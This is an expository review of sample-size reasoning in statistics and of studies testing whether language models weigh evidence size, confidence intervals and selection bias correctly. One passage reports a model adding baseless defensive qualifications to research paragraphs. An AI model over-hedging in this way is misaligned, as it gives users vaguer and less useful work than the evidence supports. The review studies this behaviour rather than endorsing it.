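# Do Language Models Respect What a Sample of Evidence Can Support?

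## What a sample can and cannot support

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about a whole group (the population) from observations of part of it (the sample). Polls, drug trials and customer surveys all work this way, and in each the sample limits what can be concluded. A small sample may differ from the population by chance, a lopsided one over-represents some people, and figures about a group may not hold for its members. People often overstep these limits, even those with statistical training. Language models now give advice, summarise studies and analyse data for very many users, so it matters whether they do too.

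A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products that run on such models. The prompt is the user's input, including any attached documents or data. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps a chain of thought, or, more plainly, written reasoning. An AI agent uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes and runs programs, so a user can give it a data file and get back a finished analysis.

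### How far chance can mislead

Suppose a chain of shops shows a new packaging design to 12 customers, and 9 prefer it to the old one. The estimate, meaning the best guess from the sample alone at the share of all customers who prefer the new design, is 75%. If 900 of 1,200 customers prefer it, the estimate is still 75%, but the larger sample supports a much firmer conclusion. Another 12 customers might easily split 7 to 5. Even if the chain's customers were evenly divided, 9 or more of a random 12 would prefer the new design about 7% of the time, while 900 or more of a random 1,200 would practically never prefer it.

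Sampling error is this chance difference between a sample's result and the population's. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a share p among n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 12 customers and 1.25 points with 1,200, so a hundred times as many customers cuts it to a tenth. The formula does not include the size of the population. As long as the sample is a small part of the population, 1,200 random customers are about as informative for a chain with a million customers as for one with fifty thousand.

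A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual textbook recipe takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval, which gives roughly 73% to 77% for the large survey. For the small one it gives 50.5% to 99.5%, and here the recipe misleads, because the range just excludes an even split and so seems to establish a majority. A better formula for small samples, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, sets out, is the Wilson interval:

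(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The Wilson interval for the 12 customers runs from 47% to 91%, so both an even split and overwhelming approval are still possible. The two formulas differ most when all 12 customers approve. The textbook interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which implies no uncertainty despite the small sample, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

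Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommended the Wilson interval and one alternative for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals again by simulation. They generated thousands of small data sets with known true values and counted how often each interval contained the true value. Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

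The "95%" means that if the survey were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. A Bayesian credible interval does have that second meaning, but it requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the survey. If all shares were equally plausible beforehand, the 12 customers give a credible interval of 46% to 91%, which is close to the original interval.

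Most people confuse the two meanings. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Critics have disputed the design of that questionnaire, but other surveys in the review also found high error rates. Language models learn from text written by people like these, so a model's fluent use of statistical terms is weak evidence that it handles the concepts correctly.

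### Who is in the sample, and what the figures describe

Lytsy and colleagues say that the 95% holds only in the absence of bias. Suppose the survey included only regulars, because staff found them easiest to ask. Regulars may like the shop's packaging more or less than other customers do. This is selection bias, an error caused by how cases came to be observed, and a larger sample does not remove it. If regulars make up half of all customers, and 75% of them prefer the new design but only 40% of other customers do, the true share is 57.5%. A survey of 1,200 regulars would still give an estimate of about 75%, with an interval of 73% to 77% that is accurate for regulars but far too high for customers in general.

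Group-level data also limit what can be concluded about individuals. Suppose head office has only each shop's average rating of the design. An average of 3 out of 5 could come from a shop where every customer gave it a 3, or from one where half gave it a 5 and half gave it a 1. Comparisons between shops can also mislead. If shops with more young customers give higher ratings, the young customers may be the ones who like the design, or the older customers in those neighbourhoods may be. Inferring how individuals behave from data about groups is called ecological inference. A related problem is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data reverses within every subgroup.

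### Too strong, too broad, too weak

Overreach is a conclusion stronger or broader than the evidence supports, and the two faults are easy to confuse. If 9 of 12 regulars preferred the new design, the claim "Our regulars will certainly prefer the new design" is about the right group but too certain. "Customers may prefer the new design" is cautious but too broad, because it extends a result about regulars to all customers. The word "may" is a hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain or limited, but here it doesn't narrow the claim to regulars, as naming them would.

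In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into two kinds of sentence edit. A scope edit widens the set of situations a claim covers, for instance by enlarging the population. A strength edit keeps that set the same but commits the writer more firmly to the claim, for instance by deleting a hedge. The two kinds are not always easy to separate. Chen and colleagues count deleting the conditions under which an effect appeared as a strength edit, though a reader could fairly take the result as a broader claim.

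Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, divides a claim further into the hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. Fitting a claim to its evidence can mean adjusting any of these, not just weakening the wording. Li adds that even when a sentence is accurate, the title or figure above it can imply a bigger claim. A slide headed "Customers choose the new look" has this problem even if the small print mentions twelve regulars.

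The opposite error is over-hedging, which means drawing a conclusion weaker or vaguer than the evidence supports. If 900 of 1,200 randomly chosen customers prefer the design, "it is unclear which design customers prefer" is wrong. Scoring schemes do not always count this as a mistake. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for detecting exaggeration in scientific papers, sorts claims into overstated, partially overstated and well-stated, so a model that hedged everything would score well. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, also has a category for understated claims, which prevents this.

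Some current models hedge too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then counted qualifications with no basis in the material the model had. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals contained 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 1.30 in rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra and 0.08 in those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers. When the model withdrew a claim outright, it was mostly correcting a real overstatement, but most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader nothing useful. The same model can evidently show both warranted and empty caution in the same task, so a raw count of hedges is a poor measure of either.

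### Changing one thing at a time

A single answer from a model is hard to grade. If a model recommends a new design based on data from 12 customers, it may have ignored the sample size, or it may have considered it and judged that a wrong choice would do little harm. Testers can learn more by comparing answers to prompts that differ only in the sample's size, source or level, and checking whether the answers change as statistical theory requires.

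| What changes | What stays fixed | What should happen to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 random customers become 1,200 | 75% prefer the design | Same estimate, much firmer |
| Random customers become regulars | 900 of 1,200 prefer it | Claims about all customers weaken; claims about regulars stand |
| Individual answers become shop averages | The customers and their opinions | Claims about individuals weaken; comparisons of shops stand |
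| The chain gets a different name | All the evidence | No change |

The last row matters as much as the others, because a model whose answers shift at random will sometimes shift in the right direction. Chen and colleagues formalize this point by scoring a judge, here a language model that decides whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, on two quantities. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores the reverse. Neither judge's verdicts depend on what the claim says, and averaging the two scores gives 0.5 for both.

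The study tested seven language models as judges, and human annotators decided which way each edit to a claim should move the verdict. With the judges set to a comparable level of invariance, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of those that altered a claim's scope or strength. All seven responded more to added scope than to added strength, by about 12 percentage points overall. These results justify some suspicion when researchers use one language model to grade another's overconfidence.

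When the sample grows, the formulas above give how much uncertainty should shrink, so a tester can check the amount. If respondents are selected differently, the right adjustment depends on how regulars differ from other customers. The survey cannot measure that difference, so a tester can often check only the direction of the change. Because models give varying answers to the same prompt, a fair comparison needs repeated runs.

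### Stating a rule, noticing it, and wording the conclusion

To respect the limits of a sample, a model has to know the rule, notice when it applies, and word its conclusions accordingly. A model may correctly say that a survey of regular customers doesn't represent all customers. But when it is given a survey file and asked which design to adopt, it also has to notice that every row has a loyalty-card number, which suggests that only regulars were surveyed, and then limit its recommendation to regulars. An exam question tests only whether the model knows the rule, while ordinary use depends on the other two abilities.

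Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between defining a concept and applying it, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. On yes-or-no classification, they gave roughly 27% wrong answers (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The reasoning behind the test holds up better. A person who can define a concept can usually apply it, so exams for people seldom check the two separately, but tests for models need to.

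Models can also word claims too cautiously. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, reports cases in which a model had the relevant clinical knowledge but did not commit to a decision. This gap ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, one of the most cautious models. Gemini's lower figure is weak evidence of better judgment, since it committed more readily in general and often to the wrong action. Telling a model to match its wording to the evidence does not necessarily fix the problem. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it added fewer baseless qualifications than when they mentioned peer review, but still far more than when they asked only for polishing.

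### Odds ratios, calibration and AUROC

One standard measure in studies of models is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 75% of regulars and 50% of newcomers prefer the new design, the odds are 3 and 1, and the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so if the confidence interval includes 1, there may be no difference between the groups. Regulars in this example are only 1.5 times as likely as newcomers to prefer the design, so an odds ratio of 3 should not be read as "three times as likely." The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups.

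A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. If it states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common score, the expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is zero, but a model can reach it without being informative. If 70% of its answers are right and it states 70% confidence in every one, it scores zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

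The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates positive cases, such as correct answers, from negative ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

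The measure also applies to signals inside a model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC measures ranking and the 45.1% is a detection rate, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The contrast still suggests that information can be present inside a model without appearing in its answer.

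## Sample size: do small samples count for less?

Sampling error shrinks as a sample grows, so a careful reader gives a small sample less weight than a large one. People often fail to do this, and psychologists have studied when and why for decades. Researchers now test language models with the same questions psychologists used, but the results are hard to interpret because the models' training data probably includes both the questions and the answers.

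### Why small samples give extreme results

The average of a random sample has a standard error of s/√n, where n is the sample size and s is the standard deviation of the individual values (roughly their typical distance from the mean). The earlier formula for shares is a special case, since yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Because n is in the denominator, small samples more often give averages far above or far below the true value.

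The best-known puzzle about sample size comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies born are boys. Which hospital records more such days, or is the number about the same?

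The answer is the smaller hospital. More than 60% boys means at least 10 out of 15 births, or at least 28 out of 45. If each birth is like the toss of a fair coin, the probability of such a day is 15.1% at the small hospital and 6.8% at the large one, or about 55 days a year against 25. The standard error of the share of boys is 12.9 percentage points for 15 births and 7.5 for 45, so a 60% share is less than one standard error above half at the small hospital and 1.3 above it at the large one.

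The same effect distorts school rankings. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, described the test scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Donors, including the Gates Foundation, had been funding smaller schools, partly because small schools so often ranked at the top. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest. A few gifted or struggling pupils can change a small school's average a lot, so small schools are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking even if size has no effect on learning.

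### How people judge small samples

Training in statistics gives limited protection. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, reprinted from 1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. The psychologists estimated how likely a further group of 10 people was to give a significant result on its own, by a one-tailed test. Their median answer was 85%.

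Tversky and Kahneman put the right answer at about 48%. A result measured in standard errors grows with √n, so if the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, 10 people will on average give 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58, slightly below the 1.645 that the one-tailed test requires. Tversky and Kahneman called the error belief in a "law of small numbers", after the law of large numbers, the theorem that large samples come to resemble their population. People who make the error expect the same of small samples.

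Students did no better on the hospital problem. Of the 95 Tversky and Kahneman asked, 53 answered "about the same", and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The students apparently judged by how typical a 60% share of boys looks of a fair process, which is the same for either hospital.

In *The Role of Sample Size in Sample Evaluation*, Bar-Hillel (1979) found that people trust larger samples more, but often judge a sample's size relative to the population. In one of her problems, two urns contain red and green beads in the same proportions, 10 beads in one urn and 100 in the other. A player draws a bead, notes its colour and puts it back, 9 times with the small urn or 15 times with the large one. When asked which urn gives a better chance of guessing the majority colour, most people chose the small one, perhaps because 9 draws seem to cover most of 10 beads. Because the player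 returns every bead, only the number of draws matters, so the large urn gives the better chance. If 60% of the beads are red, the majority colour in the sample matches the majority colour in the urn 73% of the time with 9 draws and 79% with 15.

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, offered a more general account. They separated how extreme a result is, which they called the strength of the evidence, from the amount of data behind it. In one experiment, participants knew that a coin favoured one side by 60 to 40, but not which side. After seeing the results of some spins, they stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. If both sides are equally likely beforehand, each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore

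1.5^(heads − tails).

Three heads in 3 spins and 10 heads in 17 both leave heads three ahead, so both give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. Participants were much more confident after the 3 spins because they gave too much weight to the proportion of heads and too little to the number of spins. People who reason this way are overconfident when a small sample gives a striking result and underconfident when a large sample gives a modest one.

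In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) ran experiments that paid participants for accuracy. Participants expected short runs of coin flips to be more evenly balanced than they are, but underestimated how close large samples come to an even split.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions about Sample Size*, noted that other experiments had found people quite attentive to sample size, and attributed much of the conflict between findings to the form of the question. Most people can say which of two samples is likely to give the better estimate. The hospital problem is harder because it asks them to imagine a year of samples from each hospital and compare how much the daily share of boys varies. Someone who fails it may still know that larger samples are more reliable. Similarly, a model could fail the hospital problem but answer the simpler question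 correctly.

### Models and the classic puzzles

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) reports one of the first tests of chatbots on the hospital problem. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard both wrongly chose the larger hospital. Bard correctly explained that a small sample is more likely to stray from the true percentage, but then concluded that the small hospital was less likely to see days with more than 60% boys. By August 2023, both models chose the smaller hospital, as did GPT-4, which was not tested in March.

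Bard's new answer, the small hospital, was correct, but it didn't follow from Bard's calculations. Bard estimated 1,620 such days a year for the large hospital and 450 for the small one, both more than the number of days in a year. A model that had simply picked up the published answer might well respond this way. The study recorded one answer per model on each date, and its prompt told the model to imagine being a human without reference materials, which may have encouraged human mistakes. Its results therefore don't support a firm estimate of how often any of these models failed.

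A larger study used three sample-size questions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from four companies a set of sixteen classic questions, 100 times each. Besides the hospitals and Bar-Hillel's urns, they included a question about two post offices where young men register for the draft, 25 a day at one and 100 at the other. The national average height is 5 feet 9 inches. The model has to say which post office will have more days when the average height is at least 6 feet, or whether there is no reason to expect a difference. The intended answer is the post office with 25 men. The largest models gave the right answer at these rates:

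| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ten questions about beliefs, which also covered errors such as the gambler's fallacy, newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than older models of similar scale. Large models beat smaller ones of the same generation by about 24 points. Telling the models to think like a rational investor added only about 3 points. Models have therefore improved on questions of this kind since 2023, whatever the cause.

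Models probably do well on the hospital problem partly because it appears in many textbooks, and both studies used its original wording, including the 45 and 15 births. Llama 3 70B usually got it right but never solved the post-office version, which rests on the same principle. GPT-4 solved both but then made the same mistake as Bar-Hillel's participants every time. We would not expect either pattern from a model that reliably applies s/√n.

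The post-office question is a poor test, though. Young men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so the standard error is 0.6 inches for 25 men and 0.3 for 100. An average of 6 feet is then five standard errors above the mean for 25 men and ten for 100. Both post offices would almost certainly record no such days, so "no reason to expect a difference" is a sensible reply. In the urn question, the number of beads is a distraction that could mislead a model that knows the rule but applies it carelessly. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all three questions right, including the less famous ones, though these are in print too.

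A hundred repetitions show that a model answers one wording consistently, but three questions are still a small sample of the situations in which sample size matters. A better test would change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the hospitals record the days when between 40% and 60% of babies are boys. That happens on about 70% of days at the small hospital and 86% at the large one, so the correct answer is now the larger hospital. A model that had learned only "the smaller hospital" would fail. This would resemble the failure in Mancoridis and colleagues' experiments, where models could define a concept and still misapply it.

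### Reading too much into the latest figure

Bini and colleagues also set a forecasting task, which is harder to answer from memory because the researchers generated new data for it. They showed six models charts of 40 successive values and asked them to predict later ones, revealing one more value at a time over five rounds. The series followed the rule

x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t,

where μ is a constant (zero in the simulations), ε_t is a random shock, and ρ measures how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, the latest value says nothing about the next one, and the best forecast is the long-run average. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value itself. By checking how closely a model's forecasts followed the latest value, the researchers could calculate the ρ that the model was in effect assuming.

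When predicting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true ρ. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash assumed too much persistence, especially when the true ρ was low. These models treated a single, largely random observation as a guide to the future. People had shown the same bias in an earlier experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues. Forty values do not determine ρ exactly, but the bias remained across 100 simulated series for each of six values of ρ, where chance errors should largely cancel out.

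The larger models also assumed too much persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, and giving them the formula behind the series made their one-step forecasts worse. Their advantage over smaller models therefore did not hold even after a modest change in the task. Since the series always had 40 to 44 values, the experiment cannot show whether models would trust a series of 10 less than a series of 400. It is evidence about overreacting to one data point, a bias closely related to the law of small numbers.

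### Copying 43 people as readily as 10,583

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, varied the sample size without posing a statistical puzzle. Their third study ran GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in 800 separate sessions. Each session opened with a description of a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or refuse six gambles on a fair coin. Every gamble offered a $6 win, and the possible loss rose from $2 to $7 from one gamble to the next. The prompt described the experiment as either "very small (43 people)" or "very large (10,583 people)".

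The reported behaviour also varied. In half the sessions the participants were loss-averse, meaning losses mattered more to them than equal gains, and 60% refused the gamble to win $6 or lose $5. In the other half they were gain-seeking, and 80% accepted it. The model then chose which of the six gambles it would accept itself. The researchers used its choices to calculate a loss-aversion score, based on the ratio of the $6 gain to the losses around the point where the model started refusing. A score of 1 means gains and losses count equally, and a higher score means losses count more.

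| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.218 | 1.742 |
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.257 | 1.742 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.072 | 0.940 |

Both models copied the people they had read about, and did so about as readily when there were 43 people as when there were 10,583. A test found no sign that sample size changed the amount of copying (p = .75). This doesn't prove that sample size had no effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. GPT-4o's average shift was about a fifth smaller with the 43-person experiment, while Qwen's averages suggest little, if any, discount for the smaller sample.

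How much to discount the small sample depends on the question. With 43 people, the Wilson interval for a 60% refusal rate runs from 45% to 73%, so the small experiment does not establish that most people would refuse the $5 gamble. With 10,583 people, the interval is 59% to 61%. But 43 people are more than enough to distinguish a 60% refusal rate from the 20% rate in the gain-seeking version. A reader with no previous opinion about gambling could reasonably draw nearly the same conclusion from both experiments.

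A reader with previous knowledge could not. If that knowledge is worth k observations (its evidence weight), the simplest Bayesian models give a new sample of n observations a share n/(n + k) of the final judgment. If k is 40, the small experiment gets 52% and the large one 99.6%. Psychologists and economists have written a great deal about loss aversion, and the training data of both language models must have included much of it, so a noticeable discount for the small experiment seems right.

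But the models were asked what they themselves would do, not what people in general are like, and other people's taste for gambling is a weak reason to accept or refuse a bet at any sample size. An ideal answer might have ignored both experiments. The models may also have taken the description as a hint about how to behave, in which case the number of participants would not have mattered. Another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's studies makes this more plausible. The models read that people preferred 28 units of one currency to 26 units of another, with each unit worth the same. That choice is no evidence of which currency people like, since anyone would take the larger amount, but the models still came to favour the chosen one.

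This objection limits the result but does not refute it. People commonly ask chatbots for advice and mention studies in their prompts. If a study affects the advice, its size should matter, and these models did not use the clear cue "very small". The experiment does not show whether they would also have misjudged the population. Asking them what percentage of all adults would refuse the $5 gamble, and how sure they are, would settle that. The result is also limited because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and their failure is weak evidence about models several generations newer.

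### When two groups have the same record

Newer tests of bias don't always include sample size. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures errors of judgment with questions about base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and the status quo. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing sample size, and the models it tests include OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The models read 39 statements about the behaviour of two animal communities. One community had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 good and 4 bad, so both records were 69% good. Each model then had to choose a teammate from one of the communities. A parallel task offered two companies to invest in, one with 16 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the other with 8 good and 4 bad.

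Human participants chose the group with fewer reports 46% of the time for communities and 40% for companies. GPT-5 did so 13% of the time for communities and 9% for companies, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% and 43% of the time. Mai and colleagues treat an even split as correct and call the preference for the larger group an illusion, in which models link good behaviour with whichever group has more reports.

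From the standpoint of sample size, that verdict is too harsh, because equal percentages from samples of different sizes do not carry equal information. If every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the expected share of good behaviour is (good reports + 1)/(all reports + 2), which is 67.9% for the community with 26 reports and 66.7% for the one with 13. The difference is tiny, but someone who must pick one should pick the community with more reports every time, not half the time. By this standard, it was the human participants who neglected sample size. But someone who expected most communities to behave even better than 69% would have reason to prefer the one with fewer reports, so the right answer depends on prior beliefs.

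In a follow-up, the larger community had a slightly worse record, with 16 good and 8 bad reports against the smaller one's 9 and 4. GPT-5.2 still chose the larger one 69% of the time. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that quantity can override a truly better rate. Which community has the higher expected rate again depends on the chooser's starting assumptions. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the smaller community's is higher, at 66.7% against 65.4%. But if the chooser starts by expecting 50%, as firmly as ten observations would justify, the larger community's is higher, at 61.8% against 60.9%.

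Other results are harder to defend, and they show that something other than the amount of evidence affected GPT-5.2's choices. When both communities had 13 reports, it chose the one with 7 good reports over the one with 9 in 29% of its answers. Its strong preference for the better-documented community also nearly disappeared when the groups were companies, although the statistics were almost the same.

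Reversing the reports would help separate the two explanations. If both groups have mostly bad records, the larger sample is stronger evidence that its group is bad, so someone who started out expecting 50% should choose the group with the smaller sample. A model that merely associates frequent mention with merit would keep choosing the group with the larger one. Without that test on current models, Mai and colleagues' results show that the number of reports often changes a model's choice, but not that the model is treating a larger sample as stronger evidence.

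### Ratings, reviews and written reports

Online shopping often poses the same problem, as when one product averages 5.0 from four reviews and another averages 4.7 from nine hundred. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents respond to price, ratings and the number of reviews in the expected directions, though by amounts that vary widely between models. But an agent can favor products with many reviews without respecting sample size. The number of reviews should determine how much weight the average rating gets, so nine hundred reviews should help a product with a good average and hurt one with a bad average. An agent that simply adds a bonus for having many reviews would wrongly boost the product with the bad average.

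*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that agents choosing among Amazon sellers give the most weight to rating and price, even when not told to. Any agent that ranks sellers by average rating alone will favour those with few ratings, for the same reason that small schools top the league tables. It will also steer buyers away from some good new sellers whose first customers happened to be unhappy.

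When a model writes up an analysis, it also has to tell the reader how much data there was. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), a study of reports on racial bias in California sentencing, includes one graded example. The model correctly explained that an odds ratio was not statistically significant, and it mentioned the small number of events and the resulting imprecision. But it didn't give the sample size or say whether the sample was adequate, and a human grader and a model grader each gave it half marks on that point. A lawyer could learn from this report that the result was uncertain, but not whether there were enough cases to detect a bias.

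## How many observations a model's belief is worth

Two beliefs can give the same prediction but rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one coin has come up heads once in 2 tosses and another 20 times in 40. The best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but a few more tosses should change the first estimate far more than the second.

If every rate of heads is equally plausible beforehand, the formula for the two animal communities also applies to the coins. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 2/4 for the first coin and 21/42 for the second, both 0.5. If each coin then comes up heads in 12 of 16 new tosses, the first estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second to 33/58, or 0.57.

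For someone who reasons by this formula, a belief's evidence weight (how many new observations it is worth) equals the number of observations behind it, which is 2 for the first coin and 40 for the second. Griffin and Tversky found with their biased coin that people tend to neglect evidence weight. A single answer does not reveal the weight, because the answer is "50%" for both coins, so a tester has to supply new evidence and see how far the answer moves.

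### Measuring evidence weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads, gave the model some basis for a belief about that chance, and then added new tosses, usually 16.

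The researchers set the model's belief about the coin in six ways. Four used the prompt. It either listed past tosses in order, gave only the counts from those tosses, quoted a source's claim about the coin along with how often the source had been right before, or told the model to assume a certain probability. The other two changed the model's internal activity. One added a steering vector, a fixed pattern that pushes this activity in a chosen direction, and the other copied activity from the model's reading of a long record into its reading of a short one.

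The model then estimated either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal reasoner gives the same number to both questions. By varying the share of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new tosses (κ), the researchers could fit the equation

p = c + aπ + Sκ,

where p is the model's final estimate and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S measures how much the new tosses affect it. With m new tosses, the evidence weight is

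w = m·a/S.

If an ideal reasoner has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, w should be 64. The assumption that all rates are equally plausible counts as two extra tosses, so a is 64/82, S is 16/82, and w is 16 × a/S = 64. If a model pulls all its answers halfway towards 50%, both slopes halve and w stays the same.

### What 64 tosses were worth

None of the nine models consistently gave 64 tosses a weight of 64. Written out as a record, they were worth between 20 and 53 new tosses, depending on the model and the question. As a summary of counts, they were worth between 9 and 151. Five of the models cover both ranges:

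| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did not weight the evidence more accurately. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, and by 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next toss, the largest models treated a record and a summary about equally, but they gave both too little weight.

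Some of these figures average over very different answers. After reading a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses. In most of the other answers, it took the new tosses into account. A weight of 100 therefore does not mean that the model consistently treated the summary as 100 tosses.

The three smallest models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, nearly ignored sample size. Raising the count in a summary from 8 to 64 should multiply its weight by eight, but in these models the weight changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5 for one question and between 0.8 and 1.7 for the other. Similarly, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 copied 43 people about as readily as 10,583. Larger models did respond to the count. In Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3-235B, going from 16 to 64 tosses multiplied the summary's weight by 3.2 to 4.8, close to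 the correct factor of 4, although the weights themselves were often far off.

In a simpler comparison that needs no regression, Li and colleagues chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally far after both, and this no longer held when the model was asked about the next 100 tosses.

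Even the page layout changed how much the 16 new tosses affected Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome. They had a strong effect when they began on a new line (a slope of 0.36, against 0.20 for an ideal reasoner) and none when they continued on the same line as the old record.

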